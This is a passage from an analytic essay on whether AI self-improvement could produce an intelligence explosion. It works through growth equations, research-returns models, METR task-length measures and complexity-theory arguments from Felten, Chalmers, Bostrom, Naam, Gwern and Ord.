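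Thorstad himself discusses such a relationship. Under scaling laws, a model's prediction error falls as a power of the data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) that its developers use. He observes that this improvement is slower than Chalmers's argument requires, at least on the leading estimates. This is a reasonable reply to Chalmers, but it does not rule out exponential progress, because if the inputs grow exponentially, a pure power law shrinks the error by a constant factor each year.

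Another reply concerns how the extra computing power is used. *Rebooting the singularity*, by Davidson and a co-author, defends the possibility of rapid progress against recent philosophical criticism. In the online discussion of the paper, a critic objected to treating the number of AI researchers as proportional to computing power. The critic wrote that doubling a chatbot's thinking time does not make its results twice as good, and that in OpenAI's own figures, accuracy rises linearly as computing power rises exponentially.

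The co-author answered that a laboratory would use the extra computing power to run more copies of an AI researcher on different problems, rather than to make one answer more accurate. He compared this to duplicating a talented engineer, which might be better than hiring more people, since each new hire would tend to be less able than the last. The critic expected the first few copies to increase output roughly in proportion to their number, but thought that if copies made up the whole company, they would share the same blind spots and returns would soon diminish.

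Their disagreement is easier to settle than one about units of intelligence. Researchers and the experiments they finish can both be counted, so it makes sense to ask whether twice as many copies do twice the work. Thorstad's evidence mostly concerns performance on a single task, which leaves this question open.

### Whether task length meets the challenge

The length of tasks that AI systems can complete is the best candidate for the measure Thorstad asks for. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, defines a task's length as the time a skilled person needs to complete it, and estimates the length at which a system succeeds half the time. This length has doubled repeatedly.

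*AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* treats it as a "natural" metric because it estimates a real-world quantity, unlike scores on collections of test questions. The essay's example of such a collection is FrontierMath, which it describes as 300 hard mathematics problems. A jump of 20 percentage points there means 60 more solved problems. That could reflect a real acceleration in mathematical ability, or one new skill that happened to be enough for 60 similar problems, and the score alone doesn't show which. Minutes have a true zero and don't depend on how many questions of each kind the designers included.

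Task length seems to meet Thorstad's challenge as he worded it, but he could still answer that it doesn't measure intelligence. If it did, each doubling would be as large an advance as all previous progress combined. Lewis gives the example of two consecutive versions of Anthropic's Claude, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which are further apart by this measure than Opus 4.5 is from nothing at all. Lewis suggests that the exponential curve may come from measuring tasks by how long they take people, because the time a person needs rises exponentially as a task gets harder for that person. Steady progress in difficulty would then appear as exponential progress in minutes. Thorstad could make a related argument from the table of steps, since a steady fall in errors per step is enough to make task length grow exponentially.

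He could add that developers' inputs have also grown exponentially, so task length can keep doubling even if each doubling requires computing power to more than double. A system that completes programming tasks twice as long also may not be twice as good at designing AI systems.

If these answers are right, the growth in task length doesn't prove that intelligence grows exponentially, but they don't restore the claim that it grows linearly. Progress has been roughly steady when measured by task difficulty and exponential when measured by task length in minutes. The choice of scale doesn't determine how quickly the next AI system will arrive.

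### The time to the next improvement

Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a common model of self-improvement, an equation that relates how fast an AI system's capability grows to its current capability. Any such equation needs a measure of capability. If that measure grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly, but the same systems appear on the same dates either way.

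Answering the feedback question therefore requires measuring how much sooner the next improvement arrives because the current system helps find it. Suppose a laboratory takes 12 months to halve the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality, and the resulting AI system lets it do research 1.5 times as fast. If the next halving takes 20 percent more research than the last, it arrives after 12 × 1.2 / 1.5 = 9.6 months, and progress has sped up. If it takes 80 percent more, it arrives after 14.4 months, and progress has slowed down. A rating or test score could help predict the factor of 1.5, but only after someone had measured how research speed changes with the score.

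## When a self-improving process speeds up and when it slows down

In the laboratory example, the next improvement arrived sooner if the better AI system sped up research by more than the extra difficulty slowed it down. A growth equation makes that comparison at every moment instead of once. Let I be a machine's intelligence on some scale, and suppose that the speed of improvement depends only on the level already reached:

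dI/dt = f(I)

The left side is the gain in I per unit of time. The function f reflects both how well a machine of intelligence I can design and how hard the next improvement is at that level.

### Five growth equations

A small gain dI takes a time of dI/f(I), so the time from one level to another is the sum of these small times:

t = ∫ dI / f(I)

Five choices of f cover the main possibilities. In each, k is a constant and I₀ is the starting level.

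- If f = k, then I = I₀ + kt, which is linear growth.
- If f = k log I, then I grows roughly like t log t.
- If f = k I^p with p between 0 and 1, then I grows like t^(1/(1−p)). For p = 1/2, that is t².
- If f = kI, then I = I₀ e^(kt), which is exponential growth.
- If f = kI², then I = I₀ / (1 − kI₀t), which becomes infinite at t = 1/(kI₀).

Suppose that all five processes start at I = 10 and that each gains one unit of intelligence per unit of time at that point. The integral then gives these times:

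| Speed of improvement | From 10 to 100 | From 100 to 1,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| constant | 90 | 900 | 990 |
| log I | 55 | 340 | 395 |
| √I | 43 | 137 | 180 |
| I | 23 | 23 | 46 |
| I² | 9 | 0.9 | 9.9 |

Every row starts at the same level and the same speed, yet the slowest process takes a hundred times as long as the fastest. In the first three rows, the second tenfold increase takes longer than the first. In the exponential row the two take equally long, and in the last row the second takes a tenth as long as the first. The dividing line is therefore f = kI. If doubling the intelligence less than doubles the speed of improvement, each doubling takes longer than the one before, even if the machine adds more units per year.

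The logarithmic row is Felten's equation. For large I, log I changes so slowly that the integral of dI/log I is close to I/log I. The time T needed to reach I is then about I/log I, so I is about T log T. Differentiating confirms this, because the slope of T log T is log T + 1, the logarithm of T log T is log T + log log T, and the ratio of the two approaches one as T grows. Felten's equation therefore does produce the growth he described in his second post for CITP as "barely more than linear".

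### Absolute and proportional gains

Felten's equation contains an assumption that the chess analogy doesn't supply. If exponential improvements in a machine's intelligence bring linear improvements in its performance as a designer, that performance is proportional to log I. But what does a designer's performance produce? Felten takes it to be the number of units of intelligence added per unit of time. It could equally be the percentage added, and then

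(1/I) × dI/dt = k log I, or dI/dt = k I log I

To solve this, let u = log I. The left side is the rate of change of u, so du/dt = ku, and u grows exponentially. Since I is the exponential of u, it grows doubly exponentially, as I₀ raised to the power e^(kt). With the same start as in the table, the machine reaches 100 after 16 time units and 1,000 after 25, whereas under Felten's assumption it takes 395 to reach 1,000.

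In both readings, design performance is the logarithm of intelligence, but they differ in how hard the problems get as machines improve. On Felten's reading, a designer of fixed ability adds the same number of units every year, so if it can improve a machine at level 10 by 10 percent, it can improve one at level 1,000 by only 0.1 percent. On the proportional reading, the same designer improves either machine by 10 percent, and the problems never get harder.

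Felten's first post for CITP gives a rule of thumb that favours percentages: if people naturally state a quantity's growth as a percentage per year or as a doubling time, the quantity is growing exponentially. Engineers state progress in computing that way. But the semiconductor industry sustained its steady percentage growth only by expanding its research effort, so a designer of constant ability would have fallen behind that rate. The plausible range lies between the two readings.

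Suppose the percentage gain is log I divided by I^b, where b measures how quickly the problems get harder. Any positive power of I eventually grows faster than log I, so the percentage gain eventually falls. It peaks when I is about 148 if b is 0.2, and when I is about 7 if b is 0.5. Felten's conclusion that there would be no lasting explosion therefore holds for any positive b, provided that design ability is the logarithm of intelligence. Progress could still accelerate for a while first, but how long depends on numbers we can't get from chess.

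In his Forethought paper on the dynamics of intelligence explosions, the philosopher Toby Ord describes how growth of the form I log I might arise. The number of AI researchers could grow in proportion to their combined output, while each became slightly more productive from having more colleagues to learn from. He considers this a narrow possibility because harder problems or duplicated work would easily outweigh such a small benefit.

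### Which statements survive a change of scale

A change of scale can't turn Felten's reading into the proportional one, because the two predict different dates.

Whether each doubling takes less time than the last depends on the scale used to measure progress. A quantity that grows doubly exponentially doubles faster and faster, but its logarithm grows only exponentially and so doubles at a steady rate. A claim of "accelerating progress" therefore needs a quantity whose doubling has a definite meaning, such as the number of AI researchers that a set of computers can run.

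Whether growth reaches infinity in finite time depends less on the choice of measure. In the I² row of the table, I equals 100/(10 − t), which passes every finite level before t = 10. Its logarithm rises far more slowly but also passes every finite level before then, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without bound also grows without bound. Forethought's general rule is that if neither of two measures can rise without limit unless the other does, either both reach infinity by a certain date or neither does.

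The rule fails when one of the measures has a maximum. If a system completes M tasks on average for every failure, its error rate is 1/M. If M went to infinity on some date, the share of tasks done correctly would only reach 100 percent. Ord points out that METR's task length is a measure roughly like M. An infinite value would mean perfect reliability on the sorts of tasks METR uses, but the system might still lack other abilities, such as continual learning or creativity.

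### Naam's model and its fixed budget

About four years before Felten's posts, the science-fiction writer Ramez Naam reached a similar conclusion in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, using a model in which each machine designs the next. He thinks interesting real-world problems are much harder than linear ones. In his example, difficulty grows with the square of intelligence, so a machine twice as intelligent takes four times as much work to design.

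*Complexity no Bar to AI*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, quotes the original version of Naam's argument, in which an AI twice as intelligent as the entire team that built it could design a new AI only 70 percent as intelligent as itself. The figure comes from a square-root relationship: a designer with twice the ability gets √2, or about 1.41, times as far, and 1.41 is about 70 percent of 2. Gwern objects that this can't literally be right, because the AI could easily copy itself and so "design" a machine 100 percent as intelligent.

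The calculation also leaves out what the team achieved. A team with an intelligence of 1 built a machine with an intelligence of 2, so a designer that gets 1.41 times as far should reach 2.83. Naam's updated post corrects this. The AI now designs a successor about 40 percent more intelligent than itself, the successor manages a further 19 percent, and the total gain never exceeds a doubling. In symbols, a machine of intelligence x designs one of intelligence 2√x, which gives the sequence

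2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67, ... approaching 4

At 4, the machine can only reproduce itself, since 2√4 = 4. The gains shrink and add up to a finite total, as in Chalmers's example, where each improvement is half the size of the last.

In a follow-up post, Naam presented a reader's spreadsheet that compared several degrees of difficulty. In almost every case where difficulty grew faster than linearly, improvement reached a ceiling. Gwern replies that such models give each generation the same amount of computation, so each gains less than the last. One could equally ask how much computation the next doubling requires, and a capable AI might be able to get it.

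With Naam's numbers, a machine at the ceiling has intelligence 4 and does four units of design work per generation. The intelligence of the machine it designs is twice the square root of the work done, so four copies would do 16 units and design a machine of intelligence 8. Each further doubling of intelligence would require four times as much work. The machine's doubled ability would only double the work done, so it would also need twice as many computers or twice as much time.

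The ceiling also arises because every machine starts its design from scratch. Suppose instead that each one adds to the work already done. If W is the accumulated work, then I = 2√W, and W grows at the rate I. The solution is W = t² and I = 2t, so intelligence grows linearly without a ceiling, even on a fixed number of computers. Naam's numerical limit therefore depends on details of his setup, but his broader conclusion still holds, because linear growth is not an explosion either.

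Gwern also rejects Naam's test of whether the process reaches "escape velocity". I. J. Good never required intelligence to increase forever, and the consequences depend on where the increase stops. A human brain has about 113 times as many neurons as a cat's. Gwern supposes that each added neuron brought diminishing returns, yet people have remade the planet. Even the ceiling in Naam's revised model is four times the ability of the whole team that built the first machine.

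Naam doubts that the process would start from so high a level, because the first AI more intelligent than a person would still be far less capable than the tens of thousands of people who worked on its software and hardware. Hertling (2014), in *The Singularity Is Still Closer Than It Appears*, accepts this but expects copying the AI to close the gap. Perhaps a few thousand people play chess extremely well, whereas millions of computers can run the best chess program. If Moore's law continued, an AI that at first needed 10,000 computers would need only one twenty years later.

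### Proportionality and recalcitrance

Chalmers's proportionality thesis, contrary to Felten's view of returns, is that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in design ability. If that is true, and design ability sets the speed of improvement, then f = kI and growth is exponential. Doublings would come faster only if the time each machine needs to design its successor also fell.

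The word "always" makes the thesis hard to defend. Thorstad grants that it may hold at some points, such as Turing's, but it has to hold through a long series of improvements. Chalmers could avoid the gap between intelligence and design ability by stating the thesis in terms of design ability alone, but Thorstad doesn't think the Turing example would then support it. Turing's machines arguably couldn't design anything, and his achievements suggest that he was far better than average at design, so the supposedly small difference in ability behind them may have been large. These objections leave the thesis unsupported but don't show that it is false. The first objection also applies to anyone who measures diminishing returns over a short period and assumes they will continue indefinitely.

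Bostrom models the rate at which a machine's intelligence I grows as optimization power divided by recalcitrance, or effort divided by difficulty. If the machine does the design work, effort can be taken as proportional to I. With constant recalcitrance, dI/dt is then proportional to I and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance instead falls as 1/I, as Bostrom assumes, dI/dt is proportional to I², and I reaches infinity in finite time.

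His 18-month timetable fits a slightly fuller version:

dI/dt = k I (1 + I)

The 1 in the brackets is people's constant effort, and the I beside it is the machine's own contribution, which equals theirs at the start. The constant k is set so that people working alone would double the machine's intelligence every 18 months. With the machine's help, the first doubling takes 7.5 months and all later doublings together take 10.5 months.

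Bostrom cites Moore's law and advances in software to justify his assumption that recalcitrance falls. If roughly constant effort doubles a system's capacity every 18 months, it adds twice as many units at level 2 as at level 1, so each unit takes half as much effort. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant, since the productivity of chip research fell eighteen-fold. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising, and that Bostrom's model would then not produce even exponential growth.

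That conclusion doesn't follow for chips. Bostrom defines recalcitrance as the effort needed per unit of improvement, while the eighteen-fold increase is in the effort needed per doubling. Capacity that doubles every two years grows about three-million-fold in the 43 years from 1971 to 2014, so each doubling at the end of the period added about three million times as many units as one at the beginning. The effort per unit therefore fell by a factor of about 165,000, roughly in proportion to 1/I^0.8, which is nearly as fast as Bostrom assumed. If research effort had risen in proportion to chip capacity instead of eighteen-fold, these figures would make dI/dt proportional to about I^1.8, which also reaches infinity in finite time.

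This calculation doesn't address Thorstad's other reply, that intelligence rises more slowly than chip capacity. Also, as long as people do most of the work, a tenfold improvement in chips yields much less than ten times as much research. Naam uses the chip maker Intel as an example. Its tens of thousands of employees design processors with the help of computers that run on earlier processors, but this feedback never made chip capacity double noticeably faster.

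*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* describes the missing quantity as the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much additional cognitive ability a system gains by using its present ability to improve itself. That gain depends on how steeply problems get harder and on how much of each improvement goes back into research. Yudkowsky's fizzle corresponds roughly to the rows of the table above the exponential one, and his explosion to the row below it.

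### When research gets harder but researchers multiply

Economists have an equation that separates these effects. The economist Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to explain technological progress, and recent work applies it to AI:

dA/dt = A^(1−b) × R^l

A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much an AI system can do with a given amount of computing power, and R is the research effort. With R constant, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(−b). If ideas get harder to find, the exponent b is positive and the growth rate falls as A rises. The exponent l is 1 if twice as many researchers get twice as much done, and below 1 if they get in each other's way or duplicate work.

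While people do the research, R depends on how many of them there are. Suppose now that AI systems do all of it, on a fixed stock of computers. Software that runs twice as efficiently lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to A. Leaving out the constant,

dA/dt = A^(1−b) × A^l = A^(1+l−b)

Progress accelerates if the exponent 1 + l − b is greater than 1, which means that l must exceed b. The ratio of the two is the returns parameter:

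r = l/b

Each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1. If r equals 1, growth is exponential. Forethought uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + l − b, but the threshold is the same.

The parameter r is also the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Setting l to 1 and integrating the equation shows that A^b is proportional to the total research done so far, so doubling that total multiplies A by 2^(1/b), which is r doublings. The same holds for other values of l if research input grows exponentially. In Naam's squared-difficulty example, doubling the result takes four times the work, or two doublings of input, so r is 0.5. Thorstad's figures for chips give an r of about 5, because capacity doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times.

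Since b is positive in all these cases, ideas get harder to find even when progress accelerates, so falling research productivity does not by itself imply a slowdown. With l = 1 and b = 0.5, for example, the growth rate would halve every time A quadrupled if the number of researchers stayed fixed. If the researchers were AIs running on fixed hardware, their number would quadruple too, and the growth rate would double.

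The difference between speeding up and slowing down is harder to see when r is close to 1. Suppose b = 0.5 and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. Each later doubling takes 2^(b−l) times as long as the one before. With r = 0.8, l is 0.4 and this factor is about 1.07, so the second doubling takes about 12.9 months. With r = 1.2, l is 0.6 and the factor is about 0.93, so the second doubling takes about 11.2 months.

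| Doubling | r = 0.8 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12.0 months | 12.0 months |
| 2nd | 12.9 | 11.2 |
| 3rd | 13.8 | 10.4 |
| 5th | 15.8 | 9.1 |
| 10th | 22.4 | 6.4 |
| All ten together | 167 | 90 |

With r = 1.2, the doubling times add up to about 179 months, so the equation has efficiency reaching infinity after 15 years. With r = 0.8, progress slows down and efficiency never reaches infinity, but it still increases a thousandfold in 14 years. The two cases are hard to distinguish early on because their second doubling times differ by less than two months. Ord warns that measurements of AI progress are too rough to show whether r is above or below the threshold if its true value is close to it.

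*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes an account of the same loop that calls the two outcomes a "software singularity" and a "software fizzle". According to that account, returns would in practice worsen before growth became infinite, so an accelerating process would eventually slow down.

The model makes two large simplifications. It treats AI labour as the only thing research needs, although experiments also use computing power. It also describes an increase in the number of AI researchers more than in their intelligence, so Ord prefers to call the result an efficiency explosion. He suggests this makes the model something of a lower bound, since the AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent. The model does avoid the problem of scale, because doubling A means twice as many researchers on the same computers.

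### The time around the loop

Growth equations such as these assume that every improvement starts helping with research immediately. In practice, developers have to train and test a new system before it can contribute. Hertling imagines an AI that occupies all 10,000 computers available to it and tests 1,000 ideas for improving itself. If each idea takes 10 hours of training and 2 hours of testing, the whole round takes 12,000 hours, or 1.4 years. Partly for this reason, he agrees with Naam that an AI would not leave people behind within days.

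Forethought calls the duration of one round the generation time and shows how much it changes the mathematics. If the speed of the I² process from the table changes only once per unit of time, the process goes from 10 to 11, then 12.2, then 13.7, and reaches only 61 at t = 10, when the continuous version becomes infinite. It passes 1,000 during the fourteenth step. Growth is still faster than exponential, but it can't become infinite on any date, because a finite number of finite steps can't add up to infinity.

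To reach infinity in finite time, a process needs infinitely many generations, so they must shorten towards zero quickly enough for their total time to be finite. The gains can get smaller, as long as their sum grows without limit. Chalmers's argument concerns the change from one machine to the next, so the proportionality thesis alone doesn't determine how fast machines improve. Similarly, the speed of the reaction in Fermi's reactor depends on how long each generation takes, which is determined mainly by the delayed neutrons.

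Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. AI might improve AI through loops that take seconds (changing the software around a model), months (finding better training methods) or decades (developing a new way to manufacture chips). The shortest loops cover only a small part of what makes a system better at research, so he expects their gains to run out if nothing else changes. If the generation time falls to some minimum and each generation still improves by a fixed percentage, progress accelerates for a while and then settles into exponential growth at a faster rate than before.

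### Long-run growth and its limits

Christiano's population figures are a counterexample to Felten's remark that virtually nothing grows faster than exponentially, which would, if true, be a reason to expect r to be at most 1. The research equation helps to explain these figures. In his comment on the CITP post, Christiano wrote that almost every measure of human output had grown super-exponentially over the long run, in line with the simplest economic models of self-reinforcing growth. In those models, a larger population has more ideas, and better technology supports a larger population. The economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that over the past million years the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size. A growth rate proportional to P means that dP/dt is proportional to P², as in the last row of the table.

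Economic growth stopped accelerating when extra output no longer brought proportionately more people. Christiano notes that growth has been roughly exponential since 1950. If AI systems could do research, extra output could again bring extra researchers, because people could use it to build more computers and run more copies. History suggests that growth could then accelerate again, though it also shows that this kind of feedback loop can break long before physical limits stop it.

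Every real self-improving process must eventually reach a limit. Software can't become more efficient than the best possible program for a given task and computer, so b must rise as the remaining improvements run out, and r must eventually fall below 1. Ord lists several ceilings that a process might reach before then. Even the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, even the best neural network may be an inefficient way to produce intelligence, and the available data may lack information that some skills require.

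A limit doesn't rule out an explosion below it. Suppose that the I² process can't go beyond I = 1,000, a hundred times its starting level, and that its speed falls in proportion to the room remaining:

dI/dt = (I²/100) × (1 − I/1,000)

The machine reaches 100 after 9.2 time units and 900 after 10.6, so it makes most of its progress in 1.4 time units before levelling off. If the limit were 20, it would only double. Progress can also be dangerously fast without accelerating. Ord's example is AI systems that make research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, which would fit a decade of progress into each year.

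## What complexity theory says about how far more computing power goes

In his post for CITP, Felten described computational complexity theory as the study of how much more of a goal one can achieve as computing resources grow. Complexity theorists usually approach this in reverse. They fix the goal, such as an exact answer to every problem of a certain kind, and ask how quickly the required resources grow as the problems get larger. From the answer, one can calculate how much larger a problem can be solved with more resources.

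### From costs to budgets

In *Computers and Intractability*, Garey and Johnson (1979) use the example of the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. An instance of the problem is a particular list of cities and the distances between them, and its size, n, is the length of its written description. An algorithm's running time is the largest number of steps it takes on any instance of size n.

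Suppose a computer performs a million steps per second. An algorithm that needs n³ steps solves an instance of size 20 in 0.008 seconds and one of size 60 in 0.2 seconds. An algorithm that needs 2ⁿ steps takes one second at size 20 and 366 centuries at size 60.

To turn these costs into budgets, let B be the number of steps available. If the algorithm needs n^k steps, the largest instance it can solve has a size of

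n = B^(1/k)

If it needs 2ⁿ steps, the largest size is

n = log₂ B

Multiplying B by 1,000 multiplies the size by 1,000^(1/k) in the polynomial case, but only adds log₂ 1,000, or about 10, in the exponential one. Garey and Johnson give the figures for 1,000 times more computing power, and the same formulas extend them to a million:

| Steps needed at size n | Largest size with 1,000 times the computing power | Largest size with 1,000,000 times |
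|---|---|---|
| n | 1,000 times larger | 1,000,000 times larger |
| n² | 31.6 times larger | 1,000 times larger |
| n³ | 10 times larger | 100 times larger |
| n⁵ | 4 times larger | 16 times larger |
| 2ⁿ | 10 units more | 20 units more |
| 3ⁿ | 6 units more | 13 units more |

If computing power grows exponentially over time, the size of the largest solvable problem also grows exponentially in the first four rows. It grows as fast as computing power in the first row and more slowly in the next three. In the last two rows, it grows only linearly. Felten's chess-like returns therefore correspond to problems whose work grows exponentially with their size. Chess programs fit this pattern because each extra ply multiplies the work. Machine design would fit it too if each equal step in ability multiplied the work needed for the next, but not if the work rose only with the square or cube of ability.

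The result depends on how one measures the size of a problem, just as the verdict on chess depended on whether one used Elo or its exponential. One simple way to find a factor of a number N is to try every divisor up to √N. The number of steps grows like the square root of N, but it is exponential in the number of digits, d, because √N is roughly 10^(d/2). Complexity theorists avoid this ambiguity with a convention. Garey and Johnson require a concise description of the problem, with numbers written in binary, decimal or something similar instead of tally marks, and reasonable descriptions give sizes that differ at most polynomially. Nobody has such a convention for intelligence or design ability, so machine design can't be placed in the table until someone specifies the problem and how to measure its size.

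### P, NP and EXPTIME

A complexity class groups problems by the time or memory it takes to solve them. The three classes that matter most here contain yes-or-no problems, such as whether a round trip shorter than 1,000 kilometres exists.

- P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps stays below a constant multiple of some fixed power of n.
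- NP contains the problems for which every "yes" has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. A trip of 990 kilometres is such a proof, because adding up the distances is quick, however long it took to find the trip.
- EXPTIME contains the problems that some algorithm solves in exponential time, or 2 raised to a polynomial in n.

Every problem in P is also in NP. Every problem in NP is also in EXPTIME, because an algorithm can try all possible proofs in exponential time. In 1971 Stephen Cook showed that a polynomial-time algorithm for one problem in NP, satisfiability, would provide one for all of them. Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Computer scientists call problems in NP with this property NP-complete, and any problem at least as hard as these NP-hard, whether or not it is in NP. Finding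 the shortest round trip is NP-hard. Most researchers believe that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for these problems, and so that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it.

Complexity theorists have proved that some problems need more time than others. This result is the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns first proved in 1965. In its later, sharper form, if f and g are well-behaved functions and g(n) grows faster than f(n) × log f(n), then some problem can be solved in g(n) steps on inputs of length n but not in f(n) steps.

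The proof constructs such a problem. The input is the text of a program, and the task is to run that program on its own text for f(n) steps and then give the opposite answer. If a program always solved this problem within f(n) steps, then given its own text it would have to give the opposite of its own answer, so no such program can exist. Simulating a program takes a little longer than running it directly, which is why g has to grow faster than f.

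It follows that EXPTIME contains problems that no algorithm, however clever, can solve in polynomial time, although nobody knows whether P differs from NP, NP differs from EXPTIME, or both. A large enough increase in time always brings new problems within reach, so in that sense the returns to computation never run out. But the new problems may not be worth solving. Hartmanis and Stearns built theirs specially for the proof, and researchers found the first natural examples of provably intractable problems only in the early 1970s. The theorem also compares how fast running times grow with problem size, so it implies nothing about a computer that is a thousand times faster at every size.

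### Chess on larger boards

In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein extended chess to a board of n by n squares. They proved that deciding whether a player can force a win from a given position is EXPTIME-complete, meaning that the problem is in EXPTIME and at least as hard as every other problem in that class. By the hierarchy theorem, no polynomial-time algorithm can decide it, whether or not P equals NP. Anyone can quickly check a finished sudoku grid, but a forced win in chess has no obvious short proof, because the winning player needs an answer to every possible reply at every turn.

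This theorem does not explain why chess ratings rise so slowly with computing power. A complexity class describes only how the computing resources a problem requires grow as the board gets larger, and ordinary chess is always played on 64 squares. Because that board has a finite number of positions, a table could in principle list the best move in each of them, and a program with that table would never have to search. The table would be far too large to build, but that is a fact about the 64-square board and does not follow from the theorem.

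The theorem also concerns perfect play from every possible position, including contrived ones that would never come up in a game. A program that doesn't meet that standard can still beat every human player, as chess programs have for years. The logarithm in the chess data comes from the method that programs use, which is to search a branching tree. Better pruning or a better scoring rule can improve play on the same computer without contradicting Fraenkel and Lichtenstein's theorem.

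### Near-optimal answers

Many problems take much less computation if an answer close to the best one will do. One example is finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities, when a detour through a third city never shortens the journey between two others. A simple method guarantees a tour at most twice as long as the shortest. It starts with the shortest network of roads that connects all the cities. This network can't be longer than the best tour, because dropping one leg of the tour still leaves every city connected. Following each road once in each direction visits every city and covers twice the length of the network. In 1976 Nicos Christofides improved the guarantee to 1.5 times the shortest tour, and tours found in practice are much closer to the shortest than that. Gwern cites a tour of 1,904,711 cities that by 2007 was within 0.0474 percent of the optimum.

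Extra computing power helps even more with the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that stays under a weight limit. Finding the best set is NP-hard, but an algorithm that first rounds the items' values can get within any chosen percentage of the best in polynomial time. In a standard version of this method, halving the maximum error about doubles the work, so a thousand times the computing power makes the maximum error about a thousand times smaller. An NP-hard problem therefore need not have returns that diminish as they do in chess.

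For other problems, even finding a rough approximation is NP-hard. Suppose that some pairs of towns have a direct road between them and others don't. Deciding whether a round trip by road can visit each of the n towns exactly once is NP-complete. Now set the distance at 1 for every pair with a road and at 100n for every other pair. If such a trip exists, the shortest tour has length n, and if it doesn't, every tour is longer than 100n. A method that always found a tour within a factor of 100 of the shortest would therefore show whether the trip exists, so finding such a tour is NP-hard. The same argument works for any other fixed factor. It relies on distances that no map could have, so it doesn't contradict the guarantee for ordinary journeys.

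A related result limits how much clever design can improve a fast algorithm. Suppose each condition in a list involves three true-or-false variables and fails only if all three have the wrong value. Setting each variable by a coin toss satisfies seven eighths of the conditions on average. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that guaranteeing any fixed fraction above seven eighths is NP-hard, even for lists where every condition can be satisfied. Unless P equals NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee noticeably more than coin tossing achieves on average.

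### The complexity argument against superintelligence

Several sceptics have inferred from such results that even a very intelligent machine would face the same limits as everyone else. Särelä (2005), in *Complexity tells us to maybe not fear UFAI* (UFAI means "unfriendly AI"), pointed out on a mailing list that many interesting problems are NP-hard and that an AI has no "philosopher's stone" for computing faster than is possible. He also named the main exception, which is that restricting an AI's computing power won't hold it back much if the problems that matter have good, fast approximations.

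Naam expects designing intelligence to get harder in a non-linear way, as simulating molecules does. Computing power per dollar has grown trillions of times since the 1950s, but molecules are still hard to simulate because the exact equations become unmanageable beyond a few electrons. Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, discusses jobs in Scientific American's *What the History of Math Can Teach Us*. He observes that some mathematical problems will provably always be difficult or impossible for computers, and concludes that people who can push that boundary forward need not fear for their work, at least for now.

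Walsh (2016) argues in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that even exponential improvements in computing can't keep up with an algorithm whose running time grows faster than exponentially. Nor can they solve undecidable problems, which no algorithm can solve.

Gwern reconstructs the full argument behind such remarks in eight steps:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve belong to hard complexity classes, such as the NP-hard problems.
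2. Agents can solve such tasks only when the tasks are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger tasks than the others.
4. Solving a slightly larger task brings only a slightly greater reward.
5. Slightly greater rewards have small long-term consequences.
6. An AI that became the best agent would therefore have only small long-term consequences.
7. If each AI has only small consequences, so do all AIs together.
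8. AI will therefore have only small long-term consequences.

Step 8 is a stronger claim than any of the three writers made. Walsh expected machines with superhuman intelligence within 30 or 40 years and doubted only the runaway growth. Naam was arguing against predictions of a sudden takeoff, and Myhrvold against predictions of mass unemployment. An objection to the reconstruction may therefore not refute their narrower claims.

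### Worst cases and exact answers

The claim that most tasks are hard, and that agents can solve only small ones, relies on worst-case running times. Garey and Johnson caution that a running time of 2ⁿ means only that at least one instance of each size takes that long. The simplex algorithm, a method for making the best use of limited resources, takes exponential time in the worst case but usually runs quickly. Satisfiability was the first NP-complete problem, yet Gwern quotes a 2012 study of automated planning in which a program handled an instance with almost 20 million variables and 70 million conditions in 14.5 seconds, not counting the translation into logic.

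Protein folding was one of Naam's examples of a problem with exponentially difficult cases. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins nearly as accurately as laboratory experiments measure them. It did this without a fast algorithm for every conceivable protein. Proteins in living cells have to fold reliably to work, so they are unlikely to include the hardest cases.

Naam's chemistry example also shows how much one can gain by giving up exactness. He says the computation needed by the fastest approximate methods grows with the square of the system's size, so a trillion times the computing power allows a system a million times larger. If each added electron doubled the computation needed for an exact calculation, the same increase in power would allow only about 40 more electrons. However, Naam describes the fastest methods as also the least accurate and most limited.

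Sometimes people can avoid the hard problem. Gwern notes that a warehouse robot may be worse than a person at finding its way around, but its owners can put barcodes on the floor to guide it.

None of this shows that most cases are easy. Garey and Johnson thought that exponential algorithms rarely work well in practice, and they knew of no way to predict which ones would. Programs for satisfiability have improved enormously since 1979, but someone still has to discover whether a given problem is usually easy. Walsh accepts that much of complexity theory is about the worst case and that AI relies on heuristics, methods that often work but come with no guarantee. But he argues that heuristics have fundamental limits too, and that a superhuman intelligence will be unable to solve some classes of problems even approximately. Håstad's theorem supports him, though it too is about the worst case.

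### Constant factors and larger budgets

Step 3 assumes that a much more capable agent will solve only slightly larger problems. Complexity classes ignore constant factors, so two programs in the same class can differ in speed by a factor of a thousand or more. At practical sizes, an exponential-time algorithm can even be faster than a polynomial-time one. For n = 20, an algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps is about three times as fast as one that takes n⁵. Some matrix multiplication algorithms are the fastest known in theory but would outperform others only on matrices too large for any existing computer.

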